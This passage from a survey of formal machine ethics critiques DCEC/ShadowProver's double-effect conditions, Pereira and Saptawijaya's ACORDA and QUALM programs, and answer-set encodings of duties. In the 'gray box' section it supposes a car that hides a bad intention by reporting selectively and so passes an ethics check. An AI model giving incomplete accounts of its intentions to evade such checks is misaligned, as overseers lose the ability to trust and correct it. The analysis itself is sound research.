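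Nobody appears to have proved ShadowProver correct, either. In their 2019 paper, Govindarajulu and colleagues left to future work the proofs of soundness (the algorithm proves only what the rules allow) and completeness (it finds every proof the rules allow). Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) argue in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* that such properties make no sense for calculi like DCEC, because they compare proofs with truth in a model and these calculi have no models. That is a fair point about the calculus, but the 2019 definitions compare a program with a list of rules, so they remain meaningful. The 2024 article refers readers interested in soundness and completeness to the 2019 paper, which contains no proof of either.

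### Double effect in four conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formal version of the doctrine takes as input a set Γ of background axioms, a situation σ, an agent a, an action α, a time t and a horizon H, the last moment whose consequences count. A utility function μ gives each fluent a value at each moment. Fluents with positive values are good effects, and those with negative values are bad ones. The action satisfies the doctrine if:

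- F1: Γ does not prove that α is forbidden.
- F2: the net utility of α exceeds a threshold γ.
- F3a: Γ proves that a intends at least one good effect, and F2 still holds if all other good effects are left out.
- F3b: Γ does not prove that a intends any bad effect.
- F4: Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

The printed version of F1 has an extra negation. Read literally, it would reject exactly those actions that Γ proves not to be forbidden.

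F1 and F3b require that no proof exist, which a prover can establish only by exhausting its search. If the prover times out before finding a proof that the action is forbidden, the action passes. F1 thus reverses the rule that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006, which required a robot to prove an action permissible before taking it.

The 2017 paper also states, but does not formalize, the condition that if there are bad effects, the agent would prefer a situation in which it did not have to act. Testing this requires reasoning about what the agent would do if circumstances were different, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord judged too difficult for the time being. Pereira's abductive programs, among others, use counterfactuals to test whether a harm is a means to an end.

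### The trolley simulations

The simulations use two people on the main track instead of five. The trolley advances one position per moment, and P1 and P2 stand at positions 4 and 5. In the first scenario, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 to a side track, where it kills P3. In the second, the agent can push P3 onto the main track at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills P3. Each death has utility −1, everything else has utility 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

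| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of F4 | Passes, 0.49 s | Fails, 0.055 s |

ShadowProver needed another 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios together. Both actions meet those conditions and F2, so the push fails only F4. The agent intends to save P1 and P2 because of an axiom that it ought to save them, much as experimenters tell participants to save the people on the track.

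One can check F2 by hand. In the paper it reads:

Σ (from y = t+1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) over fluents that α initiates − Σ μ(f, y) over fluents that α terminates ] > γ

Throwing the switch initiates one death, which contributes −1 at every moment. To exceed 0.5, the sum must also include the two deaths averted, which requires them to be among the fluents that the action terminates. Subtracting two deaths at −1 each would add 2, so the total would be +1 per moment and throwing the switch would pass. But P1 and P2 are alive when the agent acts, and in the event calculus an action can't terminate a death that hasn't occurred. On a strict reading, the total is therefore −1 per moment, and the doctrine forbids throwing the switch.

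So the formula gives the intended value only if "terminates" includes "prevents". The simulations show that the action prevents deaths, since P1 and P2 die in the run without it and survive in the run with it, but the printed condition doesn't compare the two runs. F3a depends on the same reading, because prevented deaths are the only good effects in these scenarios.

The result for the push also shows that the calculus defines intention narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the doctrine treats harm used as a means as intended harm. In the simulation, the agent plans to stop the trolley with P3's body but, by F3b, does not intend P3's death. This difference matters for the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, a variant that, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it, allows harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. A program that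 implemented this variant by dropping F4 would approve the push.

### When is a harm a means?

F4 depends on a test that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord devised for this purpose. To find out whether a bad effect is a means to a later good one, delete from Γ every formula that names anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer occurs, the bad effect was a means. (A stray minus sign in the printed definition does the opposite, keeping only the formulas that name those things.)

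In the trolley cases, the bad effect is P3's death, so the test deletes every formula that names P3. In the switch case, the trolley still turns onto the side track and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death was a side effect. In the footbridge case, the deletion removes the formula describing the push. Nothing then stops the trolley, and P1 and P2 die, so P3's death was a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and mention the case of hitting a window with a bat to break it. The test correctly classifies the hit as a means to breaking the window, but for a bad reason. It deletes the window as well as the bat, so there is no window left to break.

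They are content that the test gives the right answer. But it gives the wrong answer when one person receives both the harm and the benefit. Suppose a drug cures a patient's infection but damages their hearing. The hearing loss is clearly a side effect. The test deletes every formula that names the patient, so nothing shows that the patient recovers, and the hearing loss counts as a means to the cure. F4 would then forbid the treatment. The verdict changes if the programmer describes the same benefit as the end of a fluent, "infected", instead of the start of a fluent, "cured". After the deletion, nothing shows that the patient is infected, so the benefit remains and the treatment passes.

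The test can also fail to detect a means. Suppose a trapdoor would drop two men in front of the trolley, and either man would be enough to stop it. If one man is deleted, the other still stops the trolley, so neither death counts as a means. With five people on the track, F2 would also hold, and the program would approve dropping two men even though it forbids pushing one.

### Self-sacrifice, weakness of will and virtue

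The standard doctrine of double effect prohibits some heroic acts of self-sacrifice. Someone who jumps in front of the trolley to save others uses their own death as a means, which violates F4. Govindarajulu and colleagues present a revised doctrine that allows an agent to use a harm as a means if it knows that the harm affects only itself. The revision also uses the agent's beliefs about permissibility and utility instead of the facts, so an honest mistake no longer makes the action wrong.

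The exception requires a kind of belief that philosophers call *de se*. A robot may know that unit 7 will be destroyed without realizing that it is unit 7, and then it isn't knowingly sacrificing itself. This is the knife problem again, with the agent in Moe's place. Govindarajulu and colleagues sketched their proof algorithm for a fragment of DCEC that does not include such beliefs.

The group has also formalized akrasia, or weakness of will. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reproduce the eight conditions, which date from 2014, in their lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. In outline, an agent believes that it ought to do one thing but desires to do another, and knows that it can't do both. The desire overrides the belief, the agent acts on the desire, and afterward it believes that it should have done the first thing instead. In the 2014 text, the group admits that "overrides"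 is a purely mechanical stand-in for what people go through when they give in to temptation. Under the rules printed in 2024, such a lapse can also be contradictory, because agents carry out the duties to act that they recognize.

Two papers, from 2018 and 2019, also use DCEC to model virtue ethics, which judges actions by the agent's character. The 2018 paper does this through learning.

### Weighing conflicting reports

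Agents in DCEC never drop a belief, even after learning that it was wrong. If the company believes on Monday that its processing was lawful and on Tuesday that it was not, it holds both beliefs from then on. An agent believes everything provable from its beliefs, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the company then believes everything. Robots with unreliable sensors need a logic that can handle mistaken beliefs.

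In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed a simpler calculus with graded beliefs, in which an "adjudicator" program weighs reports from other agents. In their example, a military squad has to decide whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using. The adjudicator applies double effect, and everything turns on whether the utility condition holds. The reports arrive in this order:

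1. A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside, so the attack would achieve nothing.
2. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that a person is both inside and not inside. The adjudicator treats this as no opinion.
3. A radar operator detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon, which favors the attack.
4. The drone, now repaired, sees through a window that the two are civilians working on a car engine.

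The adjudicator believes, at the third of four levels of strength, that the utility condition fails, and it rejects the attack. ShadowProver took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds for each report. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that they implemented only part of the reasoning.

The formal definition does not support that result on its own. As described in prose, one claim is more reasonable than another if more agents believe it, but the formula only requires that for every agent who believes the second claim, some agent believes the first. One believer is enough, however many agents disagree. After the fourth report, the adjudicator would therefore hold at level 3 both that the condition fails and that it is met. Counting the agents resolves this by two reports to one against the attack. But those two reports contradict each other, since one drone found the building empty and the other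 saw people in it. The adjudicator compares only the reports' conclusions, although the method's stated purpose is to weigh arguments.

The 2024 article by Bringsjord and colleagues presents a fuller inductive version of DCEC. Beliefs have one of 11 strengths, from −5 ("certainly not") to 5 ("certain"). Perceiving something justifies believing it at strength 4, and hearing it from someone else justifies believing it at strength 1. Strength 5 is for mathematics. A belief now persists only as long as nothing refutes it. A second program, ShadowAdjudicator, finds competing arguments and lets stronger ones defeat weaker ones.

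A conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise. This rule is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores how doubt accumulates across premises. If each of a hospital's fifty rooms is "likely" to be empty, the rule makes it "likely" that the whole building is empty, although fifty separate chances of error could make that very unlikely.

The article tests the calculus on the Monty Hall puzzle, a puzzle-solving robot, and a simulated team of drones assessing a suspected bomb. No run took more than three seconds on a laptop.

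### Robots and guns

Bringsjord's group, the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab, has used its provers on physical robots, but only in its own demonstrations. In its 2014 work on akrasia, two robots faced a temptation to violate the principles of just war. The lab, whose project was funded by the US Office of Naval Research, gives the example of a robot that has captured an enemy soldier and must not hurt the prisoner even if it "wants" to. The lab also simulated a robot with two injured soldiers and a single medical kit. The robot first looks for a way to satisfy both duties, such as dividing the kit, and if it finds none, it forces itself to choose.

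The best-known demonstration concerned self-knowledge. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues argue that moral competence requires an agent to know what it itself ought to do. In their test, two of three robots receive a "dumbing pill" that silences them, and the third gets a placebo. When someone asks which pill each received, one robot says it doesn't know, recognizes that it has just spoken, and concludes that it got the placebo. Bringsjord told Vice that the robots sometimes failed in operation even when the code had passed every check, and that the team could not always explain why.

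PERI.2, the robot in the 2024 article, places colored blocks on a board according to visual clues. In one run it worked out that a blue square had to go in the only space left. When fog hid a clue, it could no longer justify a move. The task tests reasoning from perception but has no ethical content.

The group's most ambitious proposal is an AI system that locks a gun unless firing it is ethically permissible. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) describe it in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* and run two simulations. In the first, ShadowProver proved in under a second that an attacker's gun must lock, because people who are killed cannot reach any of their goals. In the second, it took three seconds to prove that a police officer's gun must stay unlocked, because the doctrine of double effect permits killing the attacker to save four officers.

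The 2017 test for means also clears the officer, because deleting every formula that names the attacker also deletes the threat. The four officers then survive, so the attacker's death does not count as a means. The same odd reasoning would clear someone who shot a hostage strapped to a bomb.

### The gray-box requirement

A gun that applies the doctrine of double effect has to determine what the person holding it intends. Bringsjord and colleagues list this requirement but don't explain how the gun would meet it. The same difficulty arises when the doctrine is applied to an AI system, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss it at more length in that context.

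They would like to use their conditions as a layer on top of other systems, including neural networks. Knowing a system's actions and utilities is not enough for this. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can, so only the other car satisfies the doctrine.

Intentions also cannot be inferred from a utility function alone. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to do it, because they know how unlikely it is. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, but they regard the full account as an open question.

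They therefore require a "gray box", a system that may be opaque in other ways but always exposes what it intends and what it is forbidden to do. A classical planner comes close, because its programmers give it an explicit goal and its plan lists the conditions and effects of every step. For a system that merely maximizes reward, the designers would have to break its states into good and bad effects and specify the goals it pursues on the way to high reward.

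A neural network trained from examples has no component that stores its intentions as formulas, so someone would have to infer them from its behavior or internal workings, or ask the system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that asking relies on the system's honesty.

The form of the conditions makes the problem worse, because F3b requires only that Γ contain no proof of a bad intention, so an undetected intention can't violate it. The car that likes killing dogs could truthfully report that it intends to spare the person, say nothing about the dog, and still pass.

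## Simulating moral judgment with abduction and logic programs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of double effect requires a formal statement of what an agent intends. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya automate the doctrine without any operator for intention. Their logic programs compute the effects of each available action and reject an action if someone's death is the means to its goal.

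### Looking ahead and filtering

In 2009, Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, applied a system called ACORDA to the trolley cases. In prospective logic programming, a program looks ahead to its possible futures and chooses among them:

1. It determines which actions to consider. Each action is an "abducible", a statement that the program may assume although no rule derives it. The program may assume an action only if some rule makes it an expected option and no rule counts against it.
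2. It derives the consequences of each choice. The result is a set of scenarios (technically, stable models).
3. Integrity constraints discard every scenario that contains something forbidden.
4. Preference rules compare the consequences of the remaining scenarios and discard the worse ones.

If the program lacks the information to choose, it can query a sensor or another program. It then runs the cycle again, since the answer may rule out some actions and make others available.

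With names changed for readability, the core of the switch case looks like this:

```
expect(watch).
expect(throw) <- side_track.
end(die(5)) <- consider(watch).
kill(1) <- consider(throw), on_side(X), human(X).
end(saved, unintended(N)) <- consider(throw), kill(N).
```

The arrow means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. Given that there is a side track with a man on it, the program generates one scenario in which the agent watches and five people die, and another in which the agent throws the switch, saving the five but unintentionally killing one person.

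The footbridge case has different rules for its second action:

```
expect(shove(X)) <- near(X).
stops(X) <- consider(shove(X)), heavy(X).
kill(1) <- consider(shove(X)), human(X).
kill(0) <- consider(shove(X)), object(X).
end(saved, intended(N)) <- human(X), stops(X), kill(N).
end(saved, unintended(N)) <- object(X), stops(X), kill(N).
```

A single constraint, `false <- end(saved, intended(N))`, excludes intentional killing, so it rules out shoving the man, however many people that would save. If there is also a heavy rock on the bridge, the constraint allows the agent to shove the rock.

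The program compares numbers only after this step. If N people die in one scenario and another scenario saves them but causes K unintended deaths, the program discards the first when K is smaller than N and the second when K is equal or larger. It therefore selects throwing the switch in the switch case, but it would reject a rescue that killed one person to save one.

The comparison does not check whether two scenarios describe the same situation. In one variant, either a man or a rock is on the bridge, and the program generates scenarios for both possibilities. The usual comparison would reject watching when only the man is there, because nobody dies in the scenario with the rock. Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced this comparison with a rule written for this variant, which rejects watching only when the rock is available.

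Constraints also cause trouble once someone has broken a norm. In the data case, a programmer might make "erase" and "keep" the abducible actions and write the rules about them as constraints. If the data has been processed unlawfully, the program correctly allows only erasing. But if the duty to process lawfully is also a constraint, the breach violates it in every scenario, and the program returns no action. The programmer has to leave out the broken duty, much as constrained input/output logic sets it aside.

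### Agreement with human judgments

Pereira and Saptawijaya compared ACORDA's results with the legal scholar John Mikhail's 2007 summary of people's judgments. The summary covers six cases in which one death would save five people. The footbridge and loop rows below show the results when a man is available but no rock is.

| Case | How the one person dies | People's judgment | Options left by the constraint | Final choice |
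|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley hits him on a side track | Permissible | Watch, throw | Throw |
| Footbridge | The agent shoves him and his body stops the trolley | Impermissible | Watch | Watch |
| Loop track | His body stops the trolley on a side track that leads back to the five | Impermissible | Watch | Watch |
| Man in front | He stands in front of a heavy object that stops the trolley | Permissible | Watch, throw | Throw |
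| Drop man | A switch drops him onto the track and his body stops the trolley | Impermissible | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse bridge | A switch collapses the bridge he is on, and the bridge stops the trolley | Permissible | Watch, throw | Throw |

The program's verdicts match people's judgments on all six cases. But Pereira and Saptawijaya chose the doctrine of double effect because earlier research had found that it fits such judgments, so the match mainly shows that they encoded the doctrine correctly for these cases.

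ACORDA's final choices also go further than the human data. Participants judged whether throwing the switch was permissible, and a yes did not mean that watching was wrong. Yet ACORDA discards watching in all three permissible cases. The options that remain after applying the constraint, before the final choice, better match what participants were asked.

### The loop track and triple effect

The evidence on the loop track is divided. Mikhail's summary lists diverting the trolley as impermissible, but Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality*, cite another study in which 56% of respondents found it permissible. They add that most moral philosophers also consider it permissible.

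Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to explain why diverting the trolley could be permissible. It distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occurs from acting *because* it will occur. Diverting the trolley removes the threat to the five but creates a new one, since the side track leads back to them. The man's body removes the new threat. On Kamm's account, the agent diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, not in order to hit him. If the side track were empty and the agent also pushed a man onto it, they would be acting in order that the trolley hit him, which the doctrine forbids.

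ACORDA represents the difference with two endings, one for a man already on the track and one for a man the agent put there. Under triple effect, only the second counts as intentional killing. The system can therefore reproduce either answer to the loop case, depending on which definition the programmer supplies.

The definition is also specific to this program. The footbridge program has a different label for intentional killing, so if the triple-effect constraint were copied there unchanged, it would not exclude the shove, even though Kamm's doctrine does.

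Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object to such labels in general. They argue that the programmer specifies whether a killing is intentional, so the moral verdict is already part of the description, and every new case needs a new program.

The objection is a little too strong, because in five of the six cases (all but the switch case) much the same pair of rules derives the label from whether a person or an object stops the trolley. This is only a rule of thumb about trolleys, though. Suppose a man's weight on a rope holds up a boulder, and the agent kills him so that the boulder falls onto the track and stops the trolley. His death is a means of saving the five, but the rules would classify the killing as unintended because an object stops the trolley.

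In their 2016 article, Pereira and Saptawijaya acknowledge that a constraint against impermissible actions works only if the modeller describes the case in enough detail. They offer counterfactuals as a method that depends less on such detail.

### Testing whether a harm was a means

Pereira and Saptawijaya's book *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016) uses three systems: ACORDA, Probabilistic EPA and QUALM. The first two already existed, and *Logic programming systems affording morality experiments* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016) presents QUALM as the book's own contribution.

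Probabilistic EPA extends EPA to handle uncertainty. In one example, jurors know that a man from the footbridge died on the track and that the defendant was on the bridge. Evidence that the defendant was running, or that the bridge was slippery, changes the probability that the defendant pushed him on purpose. The program returns a guilty verdict only if this probability meets a standard of 0.95.

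QUALM adds counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. To find out whether a harm was a means to a goal, it tests the statement "If the harm had not occurred, the goal would not have been achieved." If this is true, the harm was a means and the doctrine of double effect forbids the action. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

The method follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals but leaves out probabilities. The loop case needs four lines:

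```
saved <- hit.
hit <- trolley_on_side, man_on_side.
trolley_on_side <- divert.
man_on_side.
```

1. Abduce the background. QUALM looks for assumptions that explain what happened, namely that the trolley hit the man and the five survived. The only explanation is that the agent diverted the trolley, so QUALM adds this as a fact.
2. Intervene. It blocks the rule for `hit`, which makes `hit` false and leaves the causes of the collision in place.
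3. Predict. It checks whether `saved` still follows. It doesn't, so the man's death was a means.

The first step matters when an event has several possible explanations. A forest fire would not have happened without lightning if a storm was its only cause, but it would have happened anyway if there was also a barbecue.

In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya apply a counterfactual test to two bombings. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, which also ends the war, and kills the same number of civilians nearby. If the civilians had not died, the war would have continued in the first case but ended in the second. The deaths are therefore a means to ending the war only in the first case, so the doctrine of double effect forbids only the terror bombing.

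Neither program contains a label for intentional killing, which answers part of Berreby and colleagues' objection. The programs' verdicts depend instead on causal rules, which people can check against the facts without first agreeing about morality. But the modeller still writes these rules by hand and decides which effect is the harm and which is the goal.

The test also improves on Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's method of deleting every formula that names the victim. That method misclassifies a patient's hearing loss as a means to a cure when the drug causes both. If a program instead makes only the hearing loss false, the cure remains, so the test correctly classifies the hearing loss as a side effect.

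The counterfactual test can also handle two harms when either would have been enough to achieve the goal. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe two allied countries that carry out a terror bombing together. They ask what would have happened if neither had killed civilians, and the test shows that the killings were a means. Someone has to pose this joint question, because asking about each country separately would not identify either country's killings as a means.

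The counterfactual tests only one condition of double effect. The tactical bombing would pass however many civilians died, so a full check would also need to compare harms and benefits, as ACORDA does.

For triple effect, QUALM tests a second statement: "If the man had not been pushed, the trolley would not have hit him." In the loop case, nobody pushed him and the program cannot explain a push, so the statement fails and diverting the trolley is permissible. If the agent pushed him onto an empty loop, the statement is true and pushing him is impermissible.

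In another example, the verdict depends heavily on the wording. The agent diverts the trolley onto the loop and pushes a heavy cart in front of it, then learns that a heavy man was inside the cart. According to Pereira and Saptawijaya, the man's death was a means of saving the five, but triple effect permits the action because the agent pushed the cart and not the man.

The first claim does not follow from the printed program. In the program, the cart alone is heavy enough to stop the trolley, so the five would have survived even if the trolley had not hit the man. His death was therefore a side effect, and the agent does not need triple effect as a defense. The second claim relies on a test that is too broad, because the result does not depend on when the agent learned about the man. Someone who knew he was in the cart would also pass.

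### Changing rules and reusing answers

QUALM combines two earlier components, EVOLP/R and TABDUAL. EVOLP/R updates a program as facts change and can switch individual rules on and off. TABDUAL performs abduction and stores its solutions for reuse, a technique called tabling.

Pereira and Saptawijaya illustrate tabling with an aircraft example. Suppose the program has already explained a storm by assuming a towering thundercloud. If it later has to explain a lightning strike, which requires a storm and a low altitude, it retrieves the stored explanation and adds the low altitude. Before reusing an explanation, it checks that the stored assumptions are consistent with those it has already made.

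In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira use both components in a story about a robot that must defeat one of two guards to rescue a princess. The robot's survival value is 0.7 against one guard, a human ninja, and 0.4 against the other, a giant spider.

- Under a "utilitarian" rule, the robot fights only if this value exceeds 0.6. It decides to fight the ninja, and QUALM stores this solution.
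- The princess then forbids killing humans. The stored solution conflicts with her demand and the spider is too dangerous, so the robot gives up.
- She switches on a "knight" rule, which requires a rescue at any risk. The robot fights the spider and dies.

Saptawijaya and Pereira relate these techniques to the dual-process model in psychology, which holds that moral judgment combines fast intuition with slow reasoning. They compare integrity constraints to an immediate emotional rejection of using someone as a means, and preferences to deliberate weighing of consequences. Retrieving a stored solution resembles a quick judgment based on earlier reflection.

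The comparison between intuition and tabling is loose, because tabling stores solutions that the program reached by its own reasoning, whereas people's intuitions can conflict with what they conclude on reflection. The 2016 article also gives no running times for its moral examples, so it doesn't show how much time tabling saves on them.

The documented uses of these systems are in research and teaching. InterProlog's *Welcoming “Programming Machine Ethics”* (2016) announced that the company's programming environment, Prolog Studio, supported QUALM, with a menu of examples and a graph of the program's calls. It described QUALM as an experimental open-source project. Calegari's lecture slides, *Ethics and LP* (2023), presented this line of research at the University of Bologna.

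### Beliefs and intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praise Pereira and Saptawijaya's simulations but consider them too limited for the doctrine of double effect. Besides their general objection to extensional logics, they argue that propositional modelling, which gives statements no internal structure, cannot capture the quantified beliefs and intentions that the doctrine involves.

"Propositional" does not describe all of the programs. The bombing examples with one attacker are propositional, but others have rules with variables, such as `shove(X)`, and the rescue robot compares numerical values. The criticism is right about beliefs and intentions, as another version of the loop case shows. On a foggy day, an agent sees only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. The program contains these two rules:

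```
sidetrack(straight) <- foggy.
sidetrack(loop) <- not foggy.
```

In the fog, the man's death counts as a side effect under the counterfactual test, so diverting is permissible. When the fog lifts, the program receives the update "not foggy", and his death counts as a means under the same test. QUALM keeps the earlier state, so the agent can still defend the decision using the information it had at the time. The example also answers Berreby and colleagues well, because changing one non-moral fact reverses the verdict without any new label.

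The rules encode the agent's belief that the track is straight as if it were a fact about the world, but fog does not change the track's shape. Pereira and Saptawijaya say that they evaluate counterfactuals from the perspective of the agent who acts, and for that purpose the program can consist of a single set of beliefs. These rules cannot represent an agent who believes the track is straight when it actually loops, or a bystander who knows the agent is mistaken.

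The programs similarly lack a model of intention. The robot's intention to save the princess is a single atom, `intend_savePrincess`, so the rules have no access to its content. In the trolley cases, the programs use causal role in place of intention. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example, two cars each hit a dog to spare a person, and one of them likes killing dogs. The counterfactual test would classify the dog's death as a side effect in both cases, so it would clear both cars.

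Pereira and Saptawijaya aim to show that logic programs can express positions from the moral literature and reproduce the verdicts of those positions. They do not claim to defend either doctrine or to resolve the dilemmas, and they leave the formal representation of obligation and permission to others. They also leave for future work a study with human subjects on which counterfactuals matter when people judge whether an action is permissible.

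## Encoding ethical principles as answer-set programs

Each scenario that ACORDA generates is a stable model, or answer set, of a logic program. In answer-set programming (ASP), a programmer describes a problem in rules, and a solver returns the answer sets as solutions. Researchers have used ASP to judge one case under several moral principles. They have also used it to represent obligations, a task that Pereira and Saptawijaya left to others.

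### Rules, constraints and answer sets

An ASP rule consists of a head and a body, with `:-` ("if") between them. A rule with no body is a fact. A rule with no head is a constraint, and it excludes every solution in which its body holds. ASP has two kinds of negation. Strong negation, `-p`, means that p is false, which some fact or rule has to establish. Default negation, `not p`, means only that nothing establishes p.

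Here is a small program about the customer's data:

```
unlawful.
keep  :- not erase.
erase :- not keep.
```

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) defines answer sets in a way that can be applied by hand. A candidate set of atoms is an answer set if it satisfies every rule whose body holds in it, and no proper subset satisfies all of those same rules. Every answer set of this program must contain the fact `unlawful`, which leaves four candidates.

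| Candidate | Rules that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unlawful | All three | Fails, because `keep` and `erase` are missing |
| unlawful, keep | The fact and the rule for `keep` | Answer set |
| unlawful, erase | The fact and the rule for `erase` | Answer set |
| unlawful, keep, erase | Only the fact | Fails, because `unlawful` alone satisfies it |

The program has two answer sets, one for each choice open to the company. Adding the constraint `:- unlawful, not erase.` excludes the answer set in which the company keeps the data.

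Most programs also contain variables. A typical solver first grounds the program, which means replacing each rule with copies for particular objects. If there are two data items, the rule `erase(X) :- unlawful(X), not keep(X).` becomes two rules without variables. With a hundred objects, a rule with three variables could have a million copies, so grounders leave out copies whose bodies can never hold. The solver then searches much as a SAT solver does. It picks a truth value for an atom, works out what follows, and goes back to change an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction.

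### One case, several principles

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, use ASP to avoid the hand-written labels for intentional killing that they had criticized in 2015. They divide a moral judgment among four modules:

- The action model simulates the case. Given a starting situation and the agent's actions, it lists what happens and which conditions hold at each moment. Some events are automatic, such as a trolley hitting whoever is in its path.
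- The causal model links events to their consequences.
- The model of the Good rates events as good or bad.
- The model of the Right applies a moral principle and returns the permissible actions.

The action and causal models contain no ethics, so a programmer can apply a different principle to the same case by changing only the model of the Right. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, list eight principles that this framework covers, including act and rule utilitarianism, codes of conduct, Kant's rule against using people merely as means, and the doctrine of double effect. In the footbridge case, act utilitarianism forbids standing by, because pushing the man has the better overall result, while double effect forbids the push. The framework can report both verdicts but does not choose between them. Dyoub, Costantini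 and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, object that an agent therefore never receives a final decision. Berreby and colleagues left out this choice on purpose, since their framework only assesses actions.

The model of the Good can rate events by the rights they affect. An event that involves people is bad with respect to a right if it negates that right, and good with respect to every other right on the programmer's list. If the list contains life, property and privacy, stealing someone's bicycle is bad with respect to property but good with respect to life and privacy. Dyoub and colleagues describe an event's total weight as the sum of its weighted good effects minus the sum of its weighted bad ones. With equal weights, the theft comes out good, and adding more unrelated rights to the list raises its total further. The framework can instead rate events by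 values such as honesty, which avoids this problem because an event that displays neither a value nor its opposite counts as neutral.

### Which action caused the harm?

Any principle that refers to consequences depends on the causal model. In the 2017 version, a condition is a consequence of an event if the event has that effect and the condition holds afterward, even if it already held before the event. Shooting a dead body would therefore count as causing the death, unless the programmer had specified that only living people can be shot.

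Sarmiento and colleagues, including Bourgne and Ganascia, count only real changes as effects. They also deal with harms that have more than one sufficient cause. In their example, two factories stand on a lake that supplies a village with water. One makes loudspeakers and the other makes life-saving medicine. The treatment plant that normally cleans the medicine factory's wastewater has broken down. Both factories start production at the same time, and either one's waste would be enough to leave the village without drinking water.

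Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Here the answer is yes for each factory, so neither would count as a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues instead formalize the NESS test of the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Making loudspeakers was sufficient by itself, and making medicine was sufficient together with the broken treatment plant, so both factories and the breakdown caused the harm. If the loudspeaker factory had started several hours earlier, it would have been the only one of the two factories to cause the harm, because the village would already have lost its water when the other waste arrived.

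The program finds causes by working backward from a condition that holds at some moment:

1. Choose a smallest set of facts that is sufficient for the condition.
2. For each fact, find the event that made it true and after which it stayed true.
3. If that event was automatic, repeat the process for whatever triggered it, until only actions and starting conditions remain.

There may be several such sets, and every event found through any of them is a cause. QUALM's counterfactual test identified the two allied terror bombers only if someone asked what would have happened if neither had attacked. The NESS test identifies both without that question.

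Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their ASP translation is sound and complete, meaning it derives exactly the causal relations in their definition. This is the same kind of guarantee as faithfulness for an embedded logic, and it doesn't show that the definition suits ethics. Like Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's utility formula, the definition doesn't count prevented deaths, so in the switch case it treats the action as causing one death but not as causing anyone to survive. A program that weighs harms against benefits needs a separate account of prevention.

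The definition also leaves blame to a later step. In an example inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, one person closes a switch in a circuit attached to a man. A second person later closes a parallel switch while a third turns on the power. Under this definition, all three cause the shock. The second person might deserve less blame because the circuit was already closed, but Sarmiento and colleagues treat that as a question about responsibility rather than causation.

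### Four ways to write a duty

The data rules need a representation of duty that still works after a breach, which these modules don't provide. The simplest encoding is a hard constraint such as `:- not lawful.`, which excludes every answer set in which nothing establishes that the processing was lawful. A planner can use this to avoid unlawful steps, but as with ACORDA's constraints, a breach leaves the program with no solution.

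Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, keep the idea that a duty is a constraint on acceptable worlds, but allow a breach to switch it off. Their encoding of Chisholm's puzzle carries over to the data rules:

```
-lawful :- not lawful, not -lawful.
:- lawful, not -erase.
:- -lawful, not erase.
-lawful.
```

The solver may also assume either `erase` or `-erase`. The first line is an odd loop. If nothing else establishes whether the processing was lawful, the rule derives `-lawful`, which makes its own body false and removes the only support for `-lawful`. No answer set can contain such a loop. When a fact establishes `-lawful`, as in the last line, the loop has no effect, and the program has one answer set, in which the company erases the data. The contradiction from standard deontic logic does not arise, partly because "it ought to be that if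 p, then q" and "if p, then it ought to be that q" become the same constraint.

The drawback is that a plan can breach an obligation and still satisfy every constraint. If we remove the last line and let the solver choose whether the processing is lawful, the program has two answer sets. In one, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, and in the other, it processes them unlawfully and erases them. Gupta and colleagues find the corresponding pair for Chisholm's puzzle. The program does not rank the lawful answer set above the unlawful one, so a planner could choose the unlawful one.

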